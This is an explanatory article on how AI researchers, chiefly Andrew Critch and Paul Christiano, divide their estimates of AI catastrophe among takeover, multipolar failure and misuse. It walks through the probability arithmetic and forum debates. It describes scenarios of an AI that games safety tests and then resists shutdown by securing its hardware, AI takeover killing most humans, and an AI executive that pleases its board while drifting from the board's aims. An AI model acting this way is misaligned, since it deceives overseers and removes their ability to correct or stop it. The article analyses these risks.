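# How individual researchers divide their estimates of AI catastrophe between takeover, multipolar failure and misuse

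## What the estimates count and how to read them

Some AI researchers publish a personal estimate, informally called p(doom), of the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Fewer of them divide that estimate among takeover, in which AI systems take control of the world; multipolar failure, in which competition among many AIs, companies and governments does the damage without any of them taking control; and misuse, in which people use AI to kill or to rule others. Their divisions differ sharply. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, attributed 22 percentage points of his 46% total to takeover, whereas Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks most of the danger comes once AI systems already obey their users.

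Researchers mostly give these numbers in forum posts, comment threads and podcasts. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), a blog post linked on a forum, is a typical example, and raises Robins's estimate from 3.38% about a year earlier. Such posts had a small audience until September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who was resigning from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that the leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Two days later, Forlini (2026) put the post's views at more than 150 million. Coxon's warning was an old one, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, but this time people also shared numerical estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

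Press coverage then set that figure beside estimates for other outcomes or time frames. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hubinger's estimate with two others. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is also for extinction but has no deadline. The 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is for things going "really, really badly". A companion explainer, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

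### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the broader term, existential catastrophe. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines it, in effect, as the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of what its future could have been. Extinction is one of four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and later ruins its prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, for example, is an existential catastrophe even if billions of people are still alive.

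Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. A person who gives 10% for extinction and 30% for existential catastrophe has a total of 30%, because adding the two would count extinction twice.

Takeover does not correspond exactly to extinction or to catastrophe. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety group Redwood Research expects misaligned AIs in control of the world to kill a large fraction of humanity, but judges literal extinction unlikely. On that view, a 20% chance of takeover implies a much smaller chance of extinction by takeover. Some people would also not call every loss of control a catastrophe. The forum post *Levels of Doom* observes that many people already feel both disempowered and content, and so do not count disempowerment as doom. Anyone who thinks this way will exclude some futures from their total that another researcher includes.

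### Takeover, misuse and multipolar failure

Takeover means that one or more AI systems that do not share human values gain control of the world against human wishes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) illustrates this with a story in which a company trains a capable system and retrains it whenever it fails a safety test. The system learns to pass the tests without acquiring the goals the company wanted. It is helpful as long as people can easily switch it off. Once so many people depend on it that a shutdown would be extremely disruptive, it secures its hardware and pursues its own goals.

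Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause catastrophic harm or to seize power, and the AI does what they want. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. They worry that a similar group could have an AI system guide it through making a new pathogen. They also count it as malicious use when a regime relies on AI censorship and surveillance to make its power irreversible.

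Multipolar failure is catastrophe caused by the interaction of many AIs, firms or states rather than by any one of them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes companies that automate their management because their rivals do, and then trade more and more with one another, faster than regulators can follow. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, harm is hard to prove in court. Eventually the automated companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need but machines do not. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep pace, and competitive pressure leads to the same outcome each time.

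### Structural risk and the problem of overlap

The term "structural risk" is older than Critch's story. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced it in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because analysts sorted dangers into accidents and misuse, and some dangers fitted neither. Structural risk comes from actors' incentives and circumstances rather than from one actor's malice or one system's malfunction. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to widen the war, even though the railways worked as intended. AI could create a structural risk by undermining nuclear deterrence. If it let one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to strike back and feel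 pressure to strike first in a crisis, starting a war that need not itself involve AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a rough test, which is to ask whether changing one person's behaviour would reduce the danger. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have prevented the harm, it is enough to describe it as accident or misuse. If somebody else would soon have done the same thing, the structure deserves attention, just as it may be more useful after an avalanche to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off.

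The test does not yield separate categories, and its inventors did not intend it to. Hendrycks and colleagues list malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AIs as four sources of risk, but they describe a scenario that involves three of them. A race leads a company to save money on security, somebody leaks its model, and a malicious group obtains it. Many AIs may also take over together. By the end of Critch's story, automated companies run the world against human wishes, which meets the definition of takeover even though no machine planned a coup. War is even harder to classify. A war would be an accident, a misuse and the result of an arms race if two states handed their early warning to AI because each feared being slower, one system misread a signal, and a general who already wanted a war used the alarm as a pretext.

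Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural without defining a category. The category could be the risks in which structural causes are especially important, but anyone using that definition should say so and accept a vague boundary. In a later comment, the post's author was less keen even on this definition, because nobody can say what "mostly incentives" means when malice, incompetence and incentives are usually mixed. The objection is sound, because a structural share, meaning the part of a person's total that falls on multipolar or structural failure, has a definite value only once that person has decided where to count the mixed cases.

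Catastrophes also differ in speed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive hypothesis, in which catastrophe arrives as an abrupt, large-scale event, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability weaken society's resilience until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. It compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which are minor individually but significant in total. This distinction does not match the one between takeover and structural risks, since the nuclear war described above is both sudden and structural. Gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, is slow but need not end in collapse.

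The distinction still affects the count. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". A researcher who applies that definition strictly may leave a slow decline out of the total, and so report a small structural share even if they think such a decline is likely.

### What a personal probability is

Bostrom describes the relevant probability as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should assign given the evidence now available. In this sense, a cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if it is empty. A published p(doom) is one person's estimate of that credence on one date. It is not a measured frequency, because nobody has a record of other civilisations that built advanced AI.

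Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, as car insurers do, or by deriving it from a trusted model, as astronomers partly can for asteroid impacts. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment, and their estimates vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. The median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%.

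A forecaster's good record on other questions can't settle whether to believe their estimate, because overestimates of rare disasters are in practice undetectable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

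Hinton has conceded much of this, telling CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about public policy, though, and they don't object to this kind of forecasting as an academic activity. A split is still a useful summary of which scenarios a person takes seriously and in roughly what proportion. The decimals in 17.42% are not meaningful, because the same author's figure had grown fivefold in about a year.

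Bostrom gives a reason to read very low estimates with caution. If an argument puts the risk of multipolar failure at one in a thousand, the chance that the argument contains a hidden flaw may well be higher than that, and most of the remaining risk then comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

### From probabilities to shares

"A 20% chance of takeover" is an absolute probability, the chance that takeover happens at all, while "half of the risk is takeover" gives takeover's share of the total probability of catastrophe. The share is the absolute probability divided by that total, so converting either figure into the other requires knowing the total. The figures below are invented.

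| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability of catastrophe | 40% | 10% |
| Takeover | 20% (share: 50%) | 8% (share: 80%) |
| Multipolar or structural failure | 15% (share: 37.5%) | 1% (share: 10%) |
| Misuse | 5% (share: 12.5%) | 1% (share: 10%) |

A thinks takeover is two and a half times as likely as B does, but someone who heard only the shares would think B was more worried about it. A risk's share can also change when the researcher's estimate of that risk hasn't. If good news about alignment led A to cut takeover from 20% to 5% and change nothing else, the total would fall to 25% and the structural share would rise to 60%.

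The columns add up because each catastrophe appears in one row only. In general the probability that at least one of two things happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both do:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose a researcher gives 20% to takeover and 15% to multipolar failure, and both figures include the same 8% chance that many competing AIs take over together. The combined chance is 27%. Adding the two figures gives 35% because it counts the 8% twice.

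Assigning each mixed case to a single category removes the double counting, but the shares then depend on which category is chosen. For example, a researcher might put the total at 30%, made up of 15 points for takeover, 5 for bioterrorism and 10 for a war that somebody starts on purpose during an arms race. The structural share is zero if the war counts as misuse and a third of the total if it counts as structural failure, even though the researcher's beliefs are the same either way.

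Conditional estimates need to be adjusted before they are added to others. A researcher may give a 20% chance of takeover and then a 25% chance that humanity ruins its future in some other way if no takeover happens. The 25% applies only to the remaining 80% of cases, so it contributes 20 points, and the total is 40% rather than 45%. The estimates also need to cover the same period. Adding a chance of takeover within ten years to a chance of permanent dictatorship by 2100 doesn't give a valid total for either period.

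## Andrew Critch: most of the risk comes after AI systems obey their users

Andrew Critch thinks that engineers will probably keep the first very capable AI systems under control, and that humanity will probably die out anyway. He thinks the largest danger begins once each system does more or less what its user asks. In his scenario, the users are competing companies and governments, and they collectively build an economy that can run without people.

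Critch, a mathematician, describes himself on his forum profile as chief executive of Encultured AI and a part-time research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In 2012 he began working on how to control a powerful AI system. Around 2016 he concluded that researchers would neglect the risks from many interacting systems even more than the risk from a single one, because the risks from many systems are harder to state precisely.

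### The figures from 2021, 2023 and 2024

When Critch published his story about automated companies in spring 2021, he told the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy that failures of this type made up most of the probability he put on AI causing human extinction. He gave no figure for the total that year. In the comments on the story, while arguing with another researcher, Carl Shulman, he said he would pay 10% in a prediction market for the claim that, some time this century, two or more cultures would each keep giving up control over their AI until everybody died. He would sell, at 3%, the claim that a single power would take over the world.

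Someone who buys at 10% thinks the chance is at least 10%, and someone who sells at 3% thinks it is at most 3%. So if Critch saw no other serious route to extinction, his structural share was at least 10/(10 + 3), or 77%. He added that both estimates had fallen a good deal in three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss the harm their work might do and governments were putting pressure on the technology industry.

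Two years later, his risk estimates were much higher. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%, and at less than 10% without a major international effort to regulate how people use AI. He gave 15% to 25% to extinction caused by an out-of-control singleton, a single AI system that nobody can check. He gave about 50% to extinction caused by many systems interacting, some years after developers had made each one "safe" in the sense of obeying its creators and users.

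Critch previously had 10% to 15% in mind for the singleton, but raised it after watching Microsoft release AI models in a way he called reckless. That explains only part of the increase since 2021, when he would have bet against it at 3%. The two AI routes add up to between 65% and 75%. Multipolar failure accounts for 67% to 77% of that total, and 63% of the full 80% chance of extinction. The 80% is larger because it covers every cause of extinction, and Critch said only that AI would probably be a crucial part of how it happened.

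Critch gave his most detailed split in an October 2024 forum post explaining why he had moved into medical AI. He gave an 80% chance that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work a human can, before the end of 2029. He gave about 35% to humanity losing control of one of the first few AGI systems and dying out as a result, and an additional 50% to industrial dehumanization, his term for the gradual replacement of industries that serve humans by an economy that runs without them. Together these come to about 85%, and industrial dehumanization accounts for 59% of that total.

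Critch estimated that four fifths of the loss-of-control risk, or 28 percentage points, fell before 2030. In that scenario, an event before 2030 would make extinction certain, and everyone would be dead before 2040. He placed four fifths of the risk from industrial dehumanization, or 40 points, between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050.

The split therefore depends heavily on the deadline. When a commenter asked about extinction within a decade, Critch agreed that loss of control would be the more likely cause if everyone were dead by 2035. In a survey, he would appear to worry mainly about losing control of AI if the question was about extinction before 2040, but mainly about the economy if it was about 2050.

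The same commenter asked whether the two risks overlapped. Critch replied that any extinction involving a loss-of-control event counts toward the 35%, even if the uncontrolled AI system kills everyone by building an industrial economy. The 50% covers only extinctions without such an event, so he could add the two figures without double counting. Because every mixed case counts toward the 35%, 59% is a cautious figure for the structural share.

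It also implies that if people get through the arrival of AGI without a fatal loss of control, they still have a 77% chance of extinction by industrial dehumanization. Critch puts the chance of avoiding a fatal loss of control at 65%, and the chance of avoiding it but then dying out this way at 50%, which is 77% of 65%.

| Date | Takeover by one AI, or loss of control | Multipolar failure | Total | Structural share |
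|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | at most 3% | at least 10% | not given | at least 77% |
| May 2023 | 15–25% | about 50% | about 80%, from all causes | 63–77% |
| October 2024 | about 35% | about 50% | about 85% | 59% |

Critch's estimate for multipolar failure stayed at about 50% in 2024 while his other estimate rose, so the lower share doesn't mean he had become less worried about competition. The categories also changed slightly. A singleton has no rivals, whereas one of several early AGI systems could escape control and kill everyone without ever being the only one.

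Critch discussed the 85% that November on the Doom Debates podcast, in *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), and still thought industrial dehumanization was the most likely way for it to happen. He does not appear to have published a new split in 2025 or 2026, so the latest figures date from late 2024. Most of the period they cover is still to come.

### The Production Web

Critch calls his story about automated companies the Production Web, and in 2023 he still described it as his best single guess at how humanity goes extinct. It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms turn it into a "management assistant" that reads a company's cash flow and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff and even settle quarrels without them. Competition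 then pushes companies to automate more senior jobs, including the chief executive's in some firms.

Some of the automated companies that now trade with one another supply materials, land, buildings or power, and others run robots that can make almost anything from the right inputs. Together they can operate without buying anything from outside companies. One of them then develops an assistant that does engineering, including improving the management software, and within a few years nearly all the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

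Human-run banks are now too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they need to follow what is happening. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anybody, and they gradually use up what humans need to live.

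Critch writes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that one could loosely describe each company's objective as maximising production. Its real objective is a large, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the software. The companies have no built-in reason to stop before humans starve, although nobody chose that outcome.

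A robust agent-agnostic process, the term in the post's title, is one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different moments without changing where the group ends up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person not to go to the restaurant. Critch suspects that some routes to extinction are similar, so that aligning or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little and might be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

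This is why Critch varies the details. In the version where banks automate to keep up, governments do demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either relax theirs too or decline. Some citizens ask for a shutdown, but the shutdown never happens because it would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them.

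Another version takes less than two years and starts with software agents that make deals and earn digital money for themselves. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company, and by the end of the first year they are giving away 100,000 houses a day, which delights the public. In the second year, three of these organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They divide the planet into sectors to avoid fighting one another, and the scenario ends the same way as before.

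War can follow the same pattern. Critch imagines two countries that each use AI to watch the other's weapons and threaten all-out retaliation against any attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, human officers make the decision, but a faulty system misinforms them and they have public orders to retaliate, so the result is the same. Better sensors would make such a war less likely, as would an agreement that stopped each side from relying on massive threats. Critch thinks both kinds of remedy are valuable and probably necessary. He says the same about the economic stories, where the remedies are giving the AI systems stronger preferences against harming people and reducing the pressure to produce.

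The ending is the same whichever profession goes first, but Critch assumes the pressure in every version, so the repetition doesn't show that the pressure is strong enough to produce that ending. One reader, who considered the post among the most important on the subject, still found this part unconvincing. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, customers can rebel, and a significant part of the economy may never make the most efficient change available to it.

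### Would an aligned company starve its owners?

The most serious challenge to the story came from Kosoy and Paul Christiano, in the comments on the 2021 post. Kosoy thought the AI systems in it were misaligned in the usual sense, because management software that ends up killing a company's owners isn't doing what they want. It is the same problem even if many companies have it at once. But Kosoy accepted that systems serving different people might get stuck in an outcome that is bad for all of them, as when every fishing fleet overfishes the same sea.

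Christiano asked how a company could lose the goal of benefiting its shareholders if every machine in it had that goal. He argued that an aligned company would still automate, trade with the other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI would try as hard to secure them for the owners as the machines in the story try to secure electricity. An aligned AI chief executive that saw disaster approaching would also explain the danger to the board.

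Critch replied with an account of how that conversation stops happening. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Each board would prefer that all the companies slow down together, but they fail to reach a deal, and antitrust law may get in the way of one. On this account the AI follows its instructions throughout, and each board agrees to every loss of control, regretting only that its competitors did the same.

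He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He pointed out that 0.9999 is close to 1 but becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times, while 1 stays at 1. If an AI has a 0.9999 chance of making any one decision as its owners would wish, its chance of getting a million in a row right is about 4 in 10^44. But the example matters only if one wrong decision is enough to ruin everything, or if small errors build up and nobody corrects them. Christiano and Critch disagreed about whether anybody would correct them.

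Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but denied that this chief executive was highly aligned. He considered a system that keeps its board happy from one decision to the next while moving further from what the board really wants "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He would expect such a system from a company that used existing methods and made no progress on alignment.

Another participant suggested that Christiano and Critch were picturing different kinds of meetings. If a small team can bring the AI back into line in a couple of days, then it was only slightly off course, and the problem is that competition doesn't leave anyone that much time. If the correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, it was badly misaligned from the start. The participant guessed that Christiano expects corrections to become much harder as systems become more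 capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but thinks competition will eventually leave no time for them.

They also disagreed about how much a company loses by continuing to care about people. Christiano thought it would lose so little that competition would take an extremely long time to put it at a serious disadvantage. In his example, the average investor saves 99% and one person saves only 95%, spending the rest on human purposes. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold, that person's share of the world will have fallen by about half. If the percentages refer to income, and wealth grows in proportion to what people reinvest, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his argument. In either case, the person would still be thousands of times richer than before.

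Critch agreed about the long run but expected the damage to come early, while AI was spreading and small advantages decided who set the terms. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values. A faction that cares only about efficient business develops within the first culture, too gradually for any leader to see a reason to call a summit. The faction makes its culture more productive, so the second culture feels threatened and allows a similar faction to develop. The two factions cooperate with each other more easily than their host cultures do, because "produce more" is a simpler goal to agree on than everything humans value.

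Christiano could not see why the factions would cooperate. American manufacturers that gave their best ideas to Chinese rivals to raise world production would lose money and shrink, while selling the ideas for as much as they could get is what an American who cared about America would want anyway. He asked for one concrete case in which companies that valued production for its own sake would help one another and profit from it. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but companies that cared about their owners could make the same bargain. The two did not reach agreement, though Christiano had the stronger argument on this point.

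Shulman made a different argument, about governments. The United States and its allies accounted for more than $40 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion, and China for more than $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. Honest and very capable AI advisers would warn their leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them and their families along with everyone else. Only a few governments would have to agree, and they could give up some efficiency and still stay ahead of everyone smaller. Shulman compared their position to nuclear deterrence rather than climate policy, because the leaders' own lives would be at stake. He concluded that honest AI that tries to help its user would remove most of the risk, though he allowed that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly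 taking enormous risks.

In reply, one commenter described leaders who hand military decisions to AI systems that mean well but are bad at bargaining. The systems recommend commitments to retaliate, sincerely believing them to be safe, and this leads to a war that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that a system powerful enough to be given that authority would be so poor at predicting the result. The commenter answered that leaders might trust it too far because it had done well at everything else. That seems a real possibility, and Shulman's argument does depend on advisers being competent in the right field as well as honest. But the war in this scenario comes from misjudging a machine's abilities, and it depends much less on the slow economic decline that Critch's 50% is mostly based on.

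Critch accepted that the Production Web as a whole is misaligned with human culture, and said that each part is aligned just well enough for the people dealing with it to let it continue. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, remarked that the story is plausible only if both coordination and intent alignment fail, and Critch agreed. So the AI systems in his largest category follow their users' instructions closely enough to stay in business, which is far from having the same goals as their users. Another researcher could reasonably classify the same story as misalignment.

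Critch expected technology companies to work hard on making their systems do what the companies want, because they can't make money otherwise, but he saw nobody with a similar motive to arrange a truce among them. He therefore thought one more researcher would do more good working on bargaining and cooperation than on alignment. This argument is about where extra work would help, not how to label the risk, so someone could accept it while giving multipolar failure a far smaller share of the risk.

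Kosoy also replied to this, arguing that people with obedient AI could ask it to design systems that cooperate, which would reduce most of the coordination problem to alignment. In 2023, when Critch gave his 50% estimate, a commenter raised the idea again but added that it would fail if the AI systems were poor at this kind of problem, which is partly philosophical. The commenter also asked Critch whether he had a story in which humanity succeeds. Critch said he did not, but his best guess was that such a story would need a worldwide system of rules or norms covering all use of computing power.

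### Successionism

In 2024 Critch gave a different reason why companies might let people die. Christiano's objection assumes that owners want to live and want other people to live, but Critch thinks some owners don't much mind whether they or others do. He calls their attitude successionism, meaning that they expect AI to replace humanity within our lifetimes, extinction included, and accept it. An AI system that obeyed a successionist could help cause human extinction while being perfectly aligned with its user. Critch had already said in 2021 that members of the efficiency-minded faction he described would be misaligned with humanity's survival while their technology was aligned with them.

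People can arrive at successionism in several ways. Critch describes one called "sacrificial transhumanism", the belief that a future of enhanced or digital beings is worth the loss of humanity. A commenter proposed adding people who come to care, perhaps rightly, about AI systems as possible moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Critch expects the different groups to form temporary alliances despite their differences, and points out that developers can work together towards a successionist future without telling one another which version they hold.

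Critch estimates that between 1% and 10% of humans will willingly tolerate the dehumanization of the world economy. They would gain power as it went on, because they would accept changes that others resist, until AI replaced them too. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he also believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals.

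Those conversations are the only evidence he offers for the number, and they are weak evidence of what people in general would do. His colleagues are not a random sample of developers, let alone of humanity. Some may have been trying out a philosophical position that they would drop if it had real consequences. The conversations are better evidence that some people in the industry would act this way, and even a small number there could matter more than their share of the population suggests.

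Critch is no longer alone in worrying about this. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. His concern is narrower than Critch's because it is about the moral philosophy of people at a few companies. Critch also counts people who merely go along with the change while they profit from it.

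Successionism answers Christiano's question about owners but makes the risk less purely structural. Some of Critch's successionists use obedient machines knowing that everyone will die, which fits the usual definition of misuse. His split has no separate category for misuse, and he doesn't say how much of the 50% depends on people who accept extinction and how much on people who would be horrified by it but can't risk slowing down. He describes the process as "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans", so a large majority may never have consented.

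Critch proposes an economic remedy. Healthcare, farming, education and entertainment serve humans and are of little use to machines, so companies in those industries have a commercial interest in keeping people alive. If they grow quickly enough with the help of AI, they can lobby for rules that protect their customers. Critch compares this to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, except that here the special interest is humanity. This is why he was building a medical company, though he still spent at least a day a week on the problem of controlling AI.

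### Doubts about the 2024 forecast

Several people who read the October 2024 post accepted that AI was extremely dangerous but not that industrial dehumanization would be the cause of extinction. The commenter who had asked about overlap thought that if machines were powerful enough for a fatal loss of control, and attack was much easier than defence, somebody would use them to kill everyone, on purpose or by accident, before the economy had time to squeeze people out. Critch agreed about the next decade but said that his forecast ran to 2050. The longer period gives the slow process time to finish, but only if the world has such technology for ten years or more without a quick disaster. If the commenter is right about how easy attack would be, some of the 50% belongs to war or misuse.

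The commenter also asked how humans could keep regulations in their favour once they had no economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch conceded that they could not. He said that people must, almost by definition, keep some of that power, and gave them about a 15% chance of doing so. Somebody else wondered whether industries run by AI would buy up all the resources and leave none for an unautomated healthcare sector. Another reader replied that Critch's distinction is about whom an industry serves, and that AI could run the hospitals as long as humans were the patients. That reply clarifies the distinction but doesn't settle who would win a contest for land and energy. In a more sceptical comment, a reader called the balance between human-serving and machine-serving industries "a suspiciously high level of abstraction" and predicted that a flaw would appear once someone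 worked out the details.

One commenter agreed with Critch that near-term loss of control need not be the larger risk, but gave lower probabilities than he does. The commenter thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might be fairly easy to prevent if people were frightened enough, and that they probably would be. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, didn't expect people to be that frightened.

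Another commenter argued that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of the world's economic and political power. By Critch's own estimate, at least 90% of humans are not successionists. On this view, the difficulty would be getting the majority to agree that they were heading for extinction and on what to do about it, and AI could help with both. Because the process would be slow, people could use AGI to study the problem for years before the outcome was fixed.

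This reaches the same conclusion as Shulman's argument about governments, and it bears on the least secure part of Critch's forecast. It is easy to believe that competition would push companies and states towards an economy with less and less room for people, but the 77% also requires that the majority would usually fail to stop this, despite having years of warning and capable machines. Critch wrote in 2023 that he didn't think humanity had "the wherewithal to stop itself from destroying itself". That is a judgment about human institutions more than about AI, and someone who trusted those institutions a little more could accept every step of the Production Web as possible and still put its probability at a few per cent.

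## Paul Christiano: about half takeover, half other ways of ruining the future

Paul Christiano did not accept Critch's Production Web story, in which obedient companies starve their owners. Yet in April 2023 he put slightly more than half of his total probability of a ruined future on disasters other than takeover. He named war, terrorism, permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy, few of which resemble the Production Web. He put numbers on these dangers in a short forum post but hardly argued for them.

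Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He wrote the post because people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast. These were probably the numbers in TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, which quotes him giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead, and up to a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. The second figure made the headline. His post puts the chance that AI systems take over and kill most people at 11%, so anyone who read the 50% figure that way would have overstated his view more than fourfold.

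### The estimate as a tree

Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Of that, 15 points are for takeover by systems that humans build, including anything that happens before human mental work is basically obsolete. The other 7 are for cases where the AI that humans build does not take over but builds smarter AI, and a takeover happens later. When a reader asked how much later, he said that almost all the takeover probability fell within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete.

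He also estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, made up of 11% through takeover and 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The 11% is already included in his 22% estimate for takeover, so only the 9% is additional.

His broadest estimate is a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within the same ten years. This is the sum of 22 points for takeover, 9 for deaths without takeover, and 15 for ruining the future in some other way while technology is changing very fast.

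| Outcome | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI systems that humans build | 15% | 33% |
| Takeover by AI systems that those systems build | 7% | 15% |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | 20% |
| The future is ruined in some other way | 15% | 33% |
| Total | 46% | 100% |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. Takeover accounts for 48% of the total and everything else for 52%.

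Several readers drew diagrams of the estimate. A follow-up post, *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, recommends one by Michael Trazzi but warns that some of its flows are guesses. Guesses were necessary because Christiano never said how the 11 percentage points for deaths divide between the two kinds of takeover. The second kind totals only 7 points, so at least 4 of the 11 must come from the first.

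On Christiano's estimates, at least half of all takeovers would kill most people. Dividing 11% by 22% gives exactly half, but one reader noticed that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. If there were a further 3% chance that a takeover killed most people later than that, the proportion would be 14 out of 22, or 64%.

Christiano's death figures also cover outcomes short of extinction, because by "most" he meant more than half of humanity. He had included the 9% in the 46% as if it were a probability of extinction, and he admitted that this was imprecise when a reader questioned the wording. A war that killed 60% of people, but from which the survivors fully recovered, would belong in the 20% but not in the 46%.

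The remaining 11 points of takeover cover futures in which most people are still alive ten years later. Christiano thought human survival would depend mainly on whether the AI systems cared about people a little, perhaps because they had learned some common-sense morality or because their values were complicated and messy. He still counted these futures as ruined because humanity would have given up control over its destiny, though he allowed that they might not be objectively terrible. Leaving them out would reduce the total to 35%, and takeover would make up only 31% of that total.

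### The 24 points outside takeover

This estimate doesn't show how much of the risk is structural. The 9 points for deaths without takeover include both war, which may come from an arms race that neither side wanted, and terrorism, which is misuse. The other 15 points are just as mixed. A dictator might deliberately use AI surveillance to create a permanent dystopia, or a society might drift into one that nobody chose. A government might make an unwise commitment out of foolishness, or because a rival was about to make one first.

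The structural share is 52% if all 24 points count as structural failure. It is 33% if war and terrorism count as misuse and the other 15 points as structural. If a third of those 15 points comes from dictators who make their rule permanent, and that also counts as misuse, the share falls to 22%. Christiano's post is compatible with any of these figures, and with lower ones.

In the post, Christiano gave a 78% chance of avoiding takeover and a 24% chance of avoiding it but ruining the future in some other way. So he thought that if humanity avoided takeover, it would still have about a 31% chance of ruining its future. The corresponding figure for Critch in 2024 was 77%. They disagree by more than the difference between these figures, because Critch counted only extinction, while Christiano counted every kind of irreversible failure. Christiano would presumably also classify much of what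 Critch fears as takeover.

He did not see most of the 24 points as risk "from AI" in the ordinary sense. He thought there was a good chance that AI would speed up technological change and something else would kill people soon afterwards. He wouldn't blame AI for those deaths, but he doubted that the distinction would comfort most people.

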